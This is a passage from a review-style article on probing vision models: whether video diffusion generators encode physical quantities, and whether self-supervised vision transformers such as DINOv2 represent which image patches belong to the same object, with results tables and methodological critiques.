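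More data did not help with speeds and sizes outside the training range. For a ball in uniform motion, the 310-million-parameter network trained on three million videos had a velocity error of 0.012 within the range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside the range, its error was 0.427. Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks imitate the most similar training example. When they mirrored some training videos so that fast balls moved in both directions, a slow ball sometimes reversed course after the opening frames.

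### What can be read inside and what the model draws

A video generator might encode a scene correctly and still draw it badly. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that this happens in Wan, CogVideoX and LTX. They used IntPhys and InfLevel, two collections of paired possible and impossible videos similar to those in Piloto and colleagues' tests. To find the activity that corresponds to an existing video, they ran the generator backwards from the video's latent to noise. They then averaged each layer's activity over all tokens and trained a linear probe to classify the video as possible or impossible.

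Averaged over layers and both collections, the probes were right 81.27% of the time for Wan and 71.36% for V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict its own encoding of missing parts of videos. Guessing would score 50%. Probes on the VAE latents did no better than chance, so Esmati and colleagues conclude that the diffusion network itself constructs the signal. Linear probes also recovered a ball's starting position in Kang and colleagues' videos with an *R*² of at least 0.99, and its starting velocity with an *R*² of at least 0.88. On IntPhys 2, which has realistic scenes and a moving camera, every model scored only about 55% to 68%, and the generators no longer clearly outperformed the other models.

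The gap between representation and generation is partly an inference, because the probes use the network's activity on videos that the researchers supplied, while the evidence of bad physics comes from videos that generators made. A direct test would check whether the activity signals an impossible event while the network is generating it. Averaging over all tokens also discards location, so the probes cannot show whether the network encodes the object that behaves impossibly separately from the others.

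In Wan, the layers that mattered most for the output came earlier than the ones that were easiest to read. The probes did best at block 22 of 30, but adding noise to blocks 3 to 5 reduced the plausibility of the generated videos most, as scored by the same probes. Esmati and colleagues suggest that the network establishes physical structure in early blocks and makes it easy to read in later ones. Noise in an early block also passes through all the later ones, which may account for some of the difference.

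*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) challenges the claim that such models "know more than they show". At every step, a diffusion network computes an estimate of the finished sample from its activity and inputs. A probe may read a property better from the activity than from the estimate only because the activity holds the same information in a form that is easier to read. A fair comparison uses equally flexible, equally well-tuned probes on both and measures how much information the activity adds to the estimate.

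Ghorbani compared the network's activity with its estimate of the finished output in generators of human motion, which produce joint positions from which balance and falling can be calculated exactly. A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe predicted the balance of the final motion with an *R*² of 0.84 from the activity and 0.72 from the estimate. With tuned probes, adding the activity to the estimate brought no measurable gain for balance. The only clear gain was for the rate at which a jumping body falls, where adding the activity raised *R*² from 0.35 to 0.43 in one model, and this gain had nearly gone by 60% of the way through. These models animate a single body, so the result does not carry over directly to scenes of several objects. It is still a reason for caution about Chen and colleagues' results for early steps, because they compared the network's activity with the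 partly denoised latent instead of the network's estimate of the finished image.

Ghorbani also found the signal in Wan's latents, where it had seemed to be missing. When an object vanishes, one region of the video changes abruptly, but the numbers that describe the region may go up in one video and down in another. A linear probe cannot treat both changes as signs of the same event unless it is given their absolute size. With this fixed step, computed on a four-by-four grid of regions, a linear probe picked the impossible video in 77.9% of IntPhys pairs. On single videos, the best readout reached only 62.1%. The diffusion network may therefore make the signal much easier to read, but a linear probe's chance accuracy on the latents did not show that they lacked the signal.

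### Reading each object at its own place

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) asked where in the token grid a video generator stores the physics of an object. They rendered 200 videos each of a rolling ball, colliding balls and a ball thrown through the air. They added noise to the videos, ran them through large versions of Wan, CogVideoX and Open-Sora, and trained linear probes to predict quantities such as speed and gravity.

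For single balls, probes did better on a small disc of tokens around the ball, covering 1% to 2% of the grid, than on the average of all tokens. Discs of the same size away from the ball were less informative. The ball's tokens at a single moment predicted the strength of gravity with an *R*² of 0.41 to 0.81, depending on the model, while the clean latent gave 0.07 to 0.12. Gravity shows only in how motion changes over time, so the network must make information from several moments readable at the ball's location. Ghorbani's objection still applies to the comparison with the latent, because that probe was also linear.

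In the most informative test on several objects, Kneifl and colleagues trained probes on collisions of two balls and applied them to scenes with five, after rescaling each probe's output using ten of the new videos. Probes that read each ball at its own tokens transferred well in Wan and CogVideoX. Probes on the average of all tokens failed, with a median *R*² of −0.006. These two models thus encode a ball's motion in a format that also works for additional balls, without any slots. Probes on Open-Sora transferred poorly across scene changes in general, although their scores on familiar scenes were often similar to those for the other two models.

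The probes received each ball's location from the simulator, so the experiment does not show that the network itself marks which tokens belong together. A probe could also score well on one ball's tokens even if those tokens contain the other balls' speeds. Some of GOLeWM's slots similarly contained information about objects they did not cover.

Kneifl and colleagues also changed which way a ball rolled by pushing the network's activity along a direction found by a probe. This worked more often than describing the ball as rolling right in the prompt, which redirected 30% of left-rolling balls in Wan and at most 4% in the other two models. But the scene had only one ball, and the push affected tokens across the whole grid. Restricting it to the ball's tokens would require tracking the ball while the video is being generated, which they leave for future work. The same experiment with two balls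 could show whether a generator can redirect one without changing the other's path.

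## Whether pretrained vision transformers register which patches share an object

Kneifl and colleagues' probes did not show whether a network itself marks which tokens belong together. Researchers have tested this more directly in vision transformers trained on photographs. The earliest evidence came from attention maps, and later studies trained probes to compare pairs of patches.

### From attention maps to object outlines

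Each layer of a vision transformer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. The summary token also has a query, so its match scores form a map of the patches it draws on.

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced DINO in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* and noticed that the attention maps in its last layer often trace the main objects in a photograph, although training used no labels or outlines. They kept the patches that received the top 60% of the attention and compared them with outlines drawn by people, scoring the area the two share as a percentage of the total area they cover. The best head of a small transformer scored 45.9 after DINO training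 and 27.3 after training on category labels, while the random baseline scored 22.0.

Other training methods without labels produce similar maps. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found that MAE's maps could match the true outlines about as well as DINO's, while the late-layer maps of CLIP and label-trained models were much worse. These maps show which regions stand out, but a map that covers two dogs does not indicate which patches belong to which dog.

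Later methods compare the patches with one another. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024), a survey, notes that they typically compare keys, which locate objects better than queries or values. One such method, TokenCut, links every pair of patches by the similarity of their last-layer keys, then splits the patches into two groups where the links are weakest.

Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, showed that this leaves out much of the useful information. For every head in every layer, they computed the similarity between patches separately for queries, keys and values, then averaged the three results. They sorted the heads into five clusters and kept the one with the most heads from the last layer. That cluster also included many heads from earlier layers, and it usually excluded about a third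 of the last layer's heads.

TokenCut found objects more often when it used these heads instead of its usual keys. A photograph counted as a success if the predicted box and a true object's box overlapped by more than half of their combined area. With DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the success rate rose from 26.0% to 30.8% on one standard collection. It rose only to 27.5% when the heads were selected from the last layer alone, so most of the gain came from earlier layers. With DINOv2, the largest gain was from 18.3% to 30.7%.

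The measure requires only one correct box per photograph. Rawlekar and colleagues state that their method separates foreground from background but does not accurately separate individual objects. The measure therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Li and colleagues set out to test, that the tokens indicate whether any two patches lie on the same object.

### What each probe can express

Li and colleagues trained their same-object probes on ADE20K, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines drawn by people. In each pass through the data, they picked 64 random patches per photograph and trained the probes on pairs of them. Besides the linear probe and the full quadratic probe σ(**x**ᵀ*M***y** + *b*), whose matrix *M* is symmetric, they tested two other kinds on a pair of tokens **x** and **y**:

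- The diagonal quadratic probe computes σ(Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *m*<sub>*k*</sub>*x*<sub>*k*</sub>*y*<sub>*k*</sub> + *b*), which multiplies each number in one token only by the same number in the other.
- The pointwise probes first assign each patch separately to a set of labels, with probabilities **p** = softmax(*C***x** + **c**) and **q** = softmax(*C***y** + **c**). The score is Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub>*q*<sub>*k*</sub>, the probability that the two patches get the same label. In one version the labels are categories such as "car", and in the other they are individual objects.

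All the probes give the same answer when the two patches are swapped, as the relation "same object" requires. This symmetry prevents a linear probe from being correct in general, as well as in the earlier example. If two patches on a square have weighted sums *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, and two on a circle have *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>, the same-object pairs score *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>. Two of the different-object pairs score *a*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>. Both sets of scores have the same total, so no cut-off can separate them, and the probe must get at least one of the four pairs wrong, whatever the tokens contain. It can still beat a trivial baseline, for instance by giving high values to patches of sky, since two patches of sky usually belong to the same object.

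From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onward, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate. Its advantage over the diagonal probe suggests that the same-object signal is spread across combinations of embedding dimensions rather than stored in a few dedicated ones. The full probe also has many more weights, which may explain some of the difference.

Li and colleagues also infer from the category probe's lower accuracy that the tokens distinguish individual objects of the same category. This inference is weaker, because the category probe was trained to name categories, not to compare pairs of patches. It could have lost accuracy by misnaming categories as well as by treating two different cars as the same object.

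The probe for individual objects had to assign each patch to one of ten numbered outputs, and an algorithm matched the outputs to the objects in each photograph. Its lower accuracy suggests that the network does not keep a fixed list of object labels. This result does not show that the network has to compare patches in pairs to represent objects, because the quadratic probe also starts by processing each token separately. Li and colleagues write the quadratic probe's matrix as *M* = *U*ᵀ*SU*, where *U* reduces each token to a shorter vector and *S* is a diagonal matrix of +1s and −1s. The probe then compares the short vectors of two tokens, which can be read as continuous codes for objects.

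### Seven pretrained models

Li and colleagues trained the quadratic probe on seven models. The third column of the table, calculated from their results, shows what share of the 72.6% trivial baseline's errors the probe eliminated. The last column shows where in the network the probe did best, from 0 (first layer) to 1 (last layer).

| Model | Accuracy | Baseline errors eliminated | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
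| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 51% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 54% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Category labels (ViT-Large) | 84.2% | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP (ViT-Large) | 82.9% | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE (ViT-Large) | 76.3% | 14% | 0.13 |

In a photograph of overlapping deer, the probe on DINOv2-Large distinguished the animals and grouped disconnected parts of the same deer. MAE's low score helps rule out the possibility that a quadratic probe can learn the task from any tokens. MAE scored below the 77.2% that Li and colleagues report for a baseline that applies a single cut-off to the distance between two token vectors. That baseline also shows that similarity alone accounts for some of the accuracy above 72.6%.

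In an abstract of the same paper on the conference website, Li and colleagues reverse part of the ranking. They state that the ability emerges reliably in DINO, MAE and CLIP but is much weaker in models trained on ImageNet labels. The full paper's results support the ranking in the table, but the discrepancy is a good reason for other researchers to repeat the comparison.

### Whether the training objective explains the ranking

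Li and colleagues attribute the ranking to the training objectives, arguing, for example, that DINO rewards features that persist across crops. But the models also differ in other ways, several of which favour DINOv2.

One difference between DINOv2 and MAE is the training data. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 on a curated collection of 142 million images, about a million of which they retrieved because they resembled ADE20K, the collection that Li and colleagues later used for their probes. MAE was trained on the much smaller ImageNet collection. However, Oquab and colleagues also trained the same network on different collections and tested how well a linear classifier could label the regions of ADE20K photographs by category. The score was 46.6 with a large version of ImageNet, 47.7 with the curated collection and 48.5 with uncurated web images. If the choice of images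 has a similarly small effect on same-object information, it probably explains little of the gap between DINOv2 and MAE.

Image size may matter more. DINOv2's training ended with a short phase on images of 518 by 518 pixels, the size used for the probes. CLIP takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so Li and colleagues cut each photograph into crops of that size and ran them through the network separately, which meant tokens in different crops could not exchange information. If the scored pairs included patches from different crops, CLIP was at a disadvantage on large objects.

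Besides matching crops, DINOv2's student network has to reproduce the teacher's features for hidden patches. Oquab and colleagues found that this task raised the ADE20K score from 44.2 to 47.1, so filling in hidden patches is compatible with good object information. MAE may do worse because it has to predict pixels instead of features. Its features also usually need further training before they work well on other tasks, so a low probe score could mean that same-object information is present but hard to read.

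The four DINOv2 models are not independent tests either, because Oquab and colleagues trained the smaller ones to imitate the largest. Accuracy did not rise steadily with size among these four, and Li and colleagues tested each of the other objectives at only one size. The results therefore cannot show whether the gap between objectives shrinks as models grow, as the convergence view predicts.

A fairer test keeps the images and architecture fixed. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) trained the same large vision transformer on ImageNet many times while changing parts of DINO's training procedure. They measured part matching, or how often the patch features could locate the same part, such as an ear, on another object of the same category. They also measured how often the summary token's nearest neighbours gave the correct category.

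| Training procedure | Part matching | Category accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full DINOv2 objective | 42.5% | 80.4% |
| Crop matching only, with large and small crops | 32.0% | 79.1% |
| Crop matching only, with two large crops | 31.2% | 72.4% |
| Matching recoloured copies of one crop | 20.1% | 22.4% |
| Crop matching with only one large crop | 10.6% | 47.0% |
| Matching crops of two photographs from one category | 7.3% | 31.0% |
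| Predicting features of hidden patches only | 6.8% | 1.8% |

These results show that the objective and the choice of crops can make a large difference even with the same data and architecture. They also fit Li and colleagues' explanation for DINO, because part matching was much better when the network had to match shifted crops of the same photograph.

However, part matching is different from grouping patches by object. A network does well at part matching if it gives the ears of two cats similar features, which does not help to tell the cats apart. The last row is also weak evidence about MAE, because the training in that row almost completely failed, whereas MAE learns useful features. Later tests of MAE itself conflict. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports a same-object signal near chance, while *Objects as Addresses* (2026) finds a signal in MAE's attention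 heads that is at least as strong as DINOv2's.

### Three red cars and a boat

To test whether DINOv2-Large distinguishes individual objects, Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat, and applied the trained probe to each layer of the model. In the early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as red ones. Towards the middle layers, it increasingly separated the individual objects, but in later layers it grouped all the cars together.

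In a simpler image with two identical cars and a boat, pairs of patches from different cars correctly scored near 0 before layer 12. Their scores then rose gradually, and by the last of the network's 24 layers many were close to 1. The probe's accuracy on photographs peaked at layer 18, where these scores were already rising, so a layer with high accuracy on photographs can still confuse identical objects.

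Li and colleagues explain the pattern by position. They prove that if two patches look identical and have the same position code, a transformer layer gives them identical outputs, so only position can separate patches at matching places on the two cars. Linear probes became less accurate at recovering each patch's coordinates in the later layers, and their error rose markedly at layer 21. They suggest that the network uses position to separate objects and then discards it to make room for information about categories.

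This evidence comes from a few constructed images. The later layers may also keep the distinction in a form the probe doesn't detect, since *Objects as Addresses* found late attention heads in DINOv2 that still separated identical copies of a zebra.

### A small code for object identity

Li and colleagues next tried to isolate the part of a token that encodes binding. They assume that each token is a sum **h** = **f** + **b**, where **f** describes the patch's features and **b** indicates which other patches it belongs with. If patch *i* of car A looks exactly like patch *i* of car B, their features should nearly cancel:

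**h**(B<sub>*i*</sub>) − **h**(A<sub>*i*</sub>) ≈ **b**(B<sub>*i*</sub>) − **b**(A<sub>*i*</sub>)

Li and colleagues placed four copies of a red car so that the patch grid cut each one in the same way, then subtracted the tokens of car A from those of cars B, C and D. In the three directions in which these differences varied most, they formed three separate clusters, one each for B, C and D. Li and colleagues conclude that information about which object a patch belongs to occupies a small part of the token.

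A simple code for position would produce the same result. Suppose each token contains *P***r**, where **r** is the patch's position and *P* is a fixed matrix. The difference between matching patches on cars A and B is then *P*(**r**<sub>B</sub> − **r**<sub>A</sub>), which is the same for every pair because the whole car is shifted by the same amount. Each car would therefore form a tight cluster even if the network did not represent objects. Li and colleagues count any effect of position as part of the binding code, so their experiment cannot distinguish a code for objects from a code for position.

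The small number of dimensions is also less informative than it seems, because any three cluster centres lie in a plane. A stronger test would use many copies of the car in varied positions and check whether patches of the same car share a code that their positions cannot predict.

### Attention and ablations

If the network uses the same-object signal, patches should attend more to other patches of the same object. Li and colleagues compared the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next. In the middle layers the correlations were 0.163 and 0.201, so the two measures share only about 3% to 4% of their variation. They point out that attention has many other functions. The correlation is weak evidence that the signal guides attention, because visual similarity could raise both the probe's score and the attention weight.

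The ablations are more direct. In the shuffling experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues used the probe's matrix to extract the binding part of each token at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. In a second experiment, they used the true outlines to move each patch's binding part towards the average for its object. They then retrained linear classifiers to outline categories and individual objects. The scores below measure overlap with the true regions in the same way as the scores for DINO's attention maps.

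| Change to the binding part | Category outlines | Object outlines | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.618 |
| Half shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.659 |
| All shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.675 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.91 | 36.37 | not measured |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.59 | 37.02 | not measured |

Shuffling reduced the score for individual objects by about a fifth and the score for categories by about a ninth. This would be expected if the shuffled part mainly encodes which patches belong together. The DINO loss rose by about 9%, which suggests this information also helps with the training task. This loss covers only the crop-matching part of DINOv2's objective, because Li and colleagues left out the task with hidden patches.

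The study lacks a control that shuffles an equally large but unrelated part of each token. Any such shuffle at layer 18 gives the later layers unfamiliar inputs, which could reduce performance. The second experiment partly avoids this problem because it improved the object outlines by 1.9 points. But it added information from the true outlines to the tokens, so the improvement does not show that the network normally uses its own signal in the same way. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

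### What photographs cannot test

All seven models learned from photographs, and Li and colleagues trained and tested their main probes on photographs. This makes the results relevant to vision models in practical use, but photographs allow less control than rendered scenes. In a photograph, an object's category, texture and surroundings tend to go together. A car and the road under it differ in texture, for example, so a probe can often tell their patches apart without any code for individual objects. Objects in CLEVR's rendered scenes have random attributes, which removes these correlations, and a researcher can add an exact duplicate of an object to test whether the model tells the two apart.

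Synthetic test images restore some of this control. *I Walk the Line* (2026) reports same-object probes trained on images of two identical random blobs, where similarity is a much less useful cue. But DINOv2 had already been trained on millions of photographs framed by people, many more images than the rendered scenes used to train the slot models in earlier sections. Its high score therefore does not show that a vision transformer would learn to group patches if it were trained only on scenes of separate solid objects.

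DINO's training might work less well on scenes with many small objects, such as those in CLEVR. Two crops of a photograph often share its main object, but two crops of a CLEVR image with ten small objects may share only some of them, and the network might match the crops by lighting or background instead. Researchers could test this by training DINO, MAE and a slot model on the same rendered images and giving all three the same test of which image regions share an object.

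## Whether the same-object signal is more than nearness and similarity

Two patches of one object are usually close together, look alike and belong to the same category. A probe that detects any of these cues will often be right, whether or not the model represents objects. In *Objects as Addresses*, Khalil Sabri and colleagues measured how well such cues identify same-object pairs. They used AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair ranks above a random different-object pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. They sampled patch pairs from photographs as Li and colleagues had for the original same-object probe. Checking only whether the two patches had the same category scored 0.948. On pairs from a single category, nearness alone scored 0.79.

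Sabri and colleagues reconstructed the original test and found that only 1.0% of its pairs came from two different objects of the same category. A probe could therefore reach about 90% accuracy even if it failed to tell such objects apart (individuation). Three studies from 2026 remove some of these cues or measure their effect.

### How the signal changes with distance

Mayank Singal, in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained same-object probes on large versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3. For two patches of one object, the predicted probability that they belong together falls with the distance *d* between them and then levels off:

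*P*(same | *d*) = *a* e<sup>−*d*/λ</sup> + *c*

The floor *c* is the probability that remains however far apart the patches are. The term *a* is the extra probability at zero distance, and λ sets how fast that extra fades: 37% of it remains at a distance of λ patches and 14% at 2λ. For DINOv3 on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, λ was about 5.5 patches and *c* about 0.43. The average probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart.

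Large objects contain more distant pairs, so the probe does worse on them. On same-object pairs, its accuracy fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more. Singal compared objects of similar size to separate the effect of distance from that of size. The table gives the average probability for DINOv3 on ADE20K, the dataset that Li and colleagues used.

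| Object size in patches | 0–3 apart | 3–6 apart | 6–10 apart | 10–15 apart | 15–22 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 32–64 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 64 or more | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The rows are nearly the same, so distance matters much more than size. The right-hand columns are less reliable for small objects. A compact object of 16 patches measures four by four, so patches 15 apart must come from objects that are very thin or in several pieces.

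Singal attributes the decay to the model's representation because three kinds of probe all showed it, though the size of the drop varied with the probe, from 0.19 to 0.44 in DINOv3. But all three learned from pairs in which patches of one object tend to be closer together than patches of different objects. Tokens also contain information about position, so a probe could learn to use distance itself as evidence that two patches belong to different objects. Training the probes on pairs with matched distances would test this.

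The floor of 0.43 is also hard to interpret. Singal takes it as a sign that distant patches of one object remain linked. But the probes trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a probe with no information would output 0.5, which is higher than the floor. Whether 0.43 indicates a link depends on the probability the probe assigns to patches of different objects at the same distance.

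People do not show the same loss of accuracy. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, showed 72 students photographs with two dots and asked whether the dots were on the same object. The distances between the dots were the same whether the correct answer was yes or no. When both dots were on one object, people took longer to answer if the dots were further apart. But they distinguished the two cases about as well for far dots (a sensitivity of 2.84) as for close ones (2.79), where guessing gives 0.

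Adeli and colleagues also trained a small network to answer the same question from the tokens at the two dots. The network was right 91.9% of the time with DINOv3 and 89.0% with DINOv2, where guessing would score 50%. Nearness therefore cannot account for most of the signal in these models. Category could still account for it, because the two objects in a photograph often belonged to different categories.

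### Two objects of one category

Singal's probes wrongly joined patches of different objects more often if the objects were in the same category. The difference was 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3, each at the layer where it was largest. It remained at 12.6 points after matching the pairs for distance and 13.1 after matching the objects for size.

The matching procedure can remove a spurious effect. Partly hidden objects seemed to hold together 8 to 10 points better than fully visible ones, because partly hidden objects in ADE20K tend to be larger. After Singal matched the objects for size, the difference almost disappeared.

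Singal's baseline classifier joins two patches if the cosine similarity of their tokens exceeds a threshold. The baseline's accuracy fell by only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3 when the objects shared a category. Singal concludes that the probe detects more than similarity, but the additional information seems to include category, which makes the probe worse at telling individual objects apart. The comparison also depends on the baseline's overall accuracy, since a classifier that guessed at random would show no drop.

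### Two identical blobs

Two dogs or two cars in a photograph still differ somewhat in appearance. In *I Walk the Line*, Alexa Tartaglini and Michael Lepori remove these differences by using images of two identical blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart on a plain background, with a random shape and colour. They trained quadratic same-object probes on seven vision transformers and tested whether the probes used continuity, meaning that an object's outline runs unbroken from one patch to the next.

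For this they made two kinds of scrambled image. In one, they rotated every patch that contains part of a blob. In the other, they shuffled each blob's patches among the places the blob occupies. Both break the outline but keep each blob's patches in the same area. They repeated the test with pairs of thin curves. The table gives the best accuracy in any layer for five of the models, and for scrambled images it gives the higher of the two scores. Always giving the more common answer would be right 50.1% of the time.

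| Model | Blobs, intact | Blobs, scrambled | Curves, intact | Curves, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 91.2% | 85.1% | 86.9% | 76.3% |
| DINOv2 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 80.7% |
| MAE | 99.0% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
| Category labels | 95.5% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% |

The scrambled scores are far above chance. On blobs, about three quarters of the probe's advantage over chance remained after scrambling for DINOv2 and MAE. Nearness probably explains much of this, because most patches of a blob are closer to one another than to the other blob.

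Rotation also leaves the inside of a blob unchanged, since a patch of solid colour looks the same at any angle. A probe could therefore still use the connected area of colour. The curves are only six pixels thick, so they have no such interior. Scrambling lowered accuracy more for curves than for blobs in six of the seven models, which fits this explanation.

The drop from intact to scrambled images, 6 to 12 points for blobs, roughly measures how much a continuous outline contributes. It may be an overestimate, because the probes were not trained on scrambled images and could have done worse on them for that reason alone.

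### Attention heads that follow outlines

Tartaglini and Lepori then looked for attention heads that respond to continuous outlines. They took an image of one blob and slid one patch of its edge in and out of alignment with its neighbours. For each head, they measured the attention from the neighbouring patches to the moving one, then divided this by its value after a rotation that broke the outline. A value of 8 means that this attention is eight times as strong when the outline is continuous.

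Every trained model had heads with high values, mostly in the first four layers. The same heads tended to score highly on blobs, curves and photographed objects, with an average correlation of 0.66. Untrained networks showed no such preference beyond their first layer, so the heads develop in training.

For the ablation, Tartaglini and Lepori took the five highest-scoring heads in the layers before each probe and replaced their output with its average. This usually reduced probe accuracy more on intact images than on scrambled ones. They also removed 20 random sets of heads from the same layers. Each model typically had at least one layer where removing the outline heads was more selective than removing random ones.

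They call the ablation results "somewhat preliminary", partly because many models have more than five heads of this kind, and some random sets probably included them. Another weakness is that their main comparison uses the layer with the most selective effect in each model. With 12 layers to choose from, one may stand out by chance.

### Matching category and position

Sabri and colleagues returned to photographs but controlled both category and position. Both patches in every test pair lie on objects of the same category. If two patches on one zebra are three columns and one row apart, the test also includes a pair with the same separation on two different zebras. After this matching, using nearness alone to identify same-object pairs works no better than chance.

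They tested eight vision transformers without training a probe, by measuring the similarity of two patches in several parts of each model, including the tokens and the queries, keys and values of every attention head. They used labels on 102 photographs to choose the best layer and head, then kept that choice fixed for other photographs.

Similarity between whole tokens scored 0.55 to 0.63, while the best comparison within a selected head, using queries, keys or attention weights, scored 0.62 to 0.81. Value vectors from the same heads were better for identifying category. So in these heads, queries and keys differ more between two zebras than values do, because values mainly carry the category they share.

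This does not mean the tokens lack the information, because a head computes its queries and keys directly from them. The head's match score for two tokens **h**<sub>*i*</sub> and **h**<sub>*j*</sub> is **h**<sub>*i*</sub>ᵀ*W*<sub>Q</sub>ᵀ*W*<sub>K</sub>**h**<sub>*j*</sub>, where the matrices *W*<sub>Q</sub> and *W*<sub>K</sub> produce the queries and keys. A quadratic probe has much the same form, but the network learned the head's matrices during its own training, which in most of these models used no labels that identify individual objects.

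Low similarity scores can also be misleading. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, gave several models images of white noise, which has no spatial structure. Some directions in the last layer's keys still formed smooth patterns across the image. In DINOv3-Base, 2% of the directions did this and accounted for 65% of the variation between patches in photographs. They therefore dominate any comparison that weights all directions equally.

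When Lin and colleagues scaled these directions down, the key-similarity method TokenCut found an object in 68.1% of photographs, up from 42.5%. Scaling down the same number of random directions made no difference. This shows that object information can be present even when plain similarity hardly reveals it. The result does not concern individuation, because TokenCut separates one object from its background.

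### The attention address

The heads that Sabri and colleagues selected have a common pattern: patches of one object tend to direct their attention to the same region. To measure this, they calculate an attention address for each patch *i*, the average position it attends to:

**μ**<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> **p**<sub>*j*</sub>

Here **p**<sub>*j*</sub> is the row and column of patch *j*, and *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the share of patch *i*'s attention that goes to patch *j*. The shares add up to one.

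Suppose a patch on the head of zebra A gives 0.5 of its attention to row 6, column 3, another 0.3 to row 7, column 3, and 0.2 to row 6, column 5, so its address is row 6.3, column 3.4. A patch on the same zebra's leg gives 0.4 each to row 6, column 3 and row 7, column 3, and 0.2 to row 7, column 4, so its address is row 6.6, column 3.2. A patch on zebra B's head gives 0.6 to row 6, column 10 and 0.4 to row 7, column 11, so its address is row 6.4, column 10.4. The two addresses for zebra A are less than half a patch apart, and zebra B's address is about seven patches from both, although the two heads may look alike.

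Patches might share an address only because each attends to its own surroundings. Sabri and colleagues tested this by replacing the real attention with a pattern that depended only on distance. On the matched pairs, real addresses in DINOv2 scored 0.870, those from the distance-only pattern 0.518, and those from a different photograph 0.523. The addresses therefore depend on the objects in the scene.

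Addresses also depend on more than appearance. In photographs with several people, Sabri and colleagues compared pairs of different body parts, such as a head and a torso, from either the same person or two people. Addresses distinguished same-person pairs from different-person pairs with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for token similarity.

A stricter test used two pixel-identical zebras pasted onto a background. The copies had separate addresses in all nine scenes. When one copy moved, its address in DINOv2 moved by 4.68 patches on average, while the stationary copy's moved by 0.98. Nine scenes made from three zebras are a small sample, but because the copies are identical, the head can distinguish them only by position.

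### Redirecting attention to another person

Sabri and colleagues then examined how a query selects a region, using one head in layer 10 of DINOv2-Base. They averaged the head's keys at each position across the 102 photographs, which removes most of the image content. A quadratic function of row *r* and column *c* explained 91% of the remaining variation, so five numbers, one each for *r*, *c*, *r*², *c*² and *rc*, describe how a query responds to position. Sabri and colleagues call them the spatial request.

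For example, the numbers (12, 6, −1, −1, 0) give each location the score 12*r* + 6*c* − *r*² − *c*². This equals 45 − (*r* − 6)² − (*c* − 3)², so it is highest at row 6, column 3. The real requests explained 62% of the variation in attention addresses. The rest depends on image content in the keys.

To test whether the request controls attention, Sabri and colleagues used 215 photographs with several people. In each, they replaced the request of a patch on person A with that of a patch on person B and ran the model again. They measured attention to B minus attention to A, which ranges from −1 to +1. The swap raised this difference from −0.50 to +0.22, reversing the preference from A to B. Equally large random changes to the query that left the request intact had almost no effect. The swap also reversed the preference in the selected heads of six of the other seven models.

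The effect was mostly confined to the edited head. In two later heads, attention shifted slightly towards B but still favoured A. The edit changed only one patch's query in one head, so a small effect elsewhere is not surprising. The experiment shows that the query controls where this head attends, but not that the rest of the network uses the result to distinguish people.

### Grouping patches by their requests

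If patches of one object have similar requests, clustering the requests should recover the objects. Sabri and colleagues tested this on 1,587 photographs with repeated objects, using a clustering method that does not require the number of objects in advance. They scored how well the clusters matched the true grouping of object patches, where 1 is a perfect match and random grouping scores about 0.

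For DINOv2, requests scored 0.615 and final-layer tokens scored 0.289. Clustering the patches by their coordinates scored 0.325, and adding coordinates to the tokens scored 0.403, so position alone does not explain the difference. The next table compares seven of the eight models, leaving out a variant of DINOv2. SigLIP is a model similar to CLIP. The middle columns give AUC on the matched pairs.

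| Model | Token similarity | Attention in selected head | Grouping by final tokens | Grouping by requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.593 | 0.627 | 0.194 | 0.398 |
| DINOv2 | 0.563 | 0.795 | 0.289 | 0.615 |
| DINOv3 | 0.605 | 0.810 | 0.380 | 0.585 |
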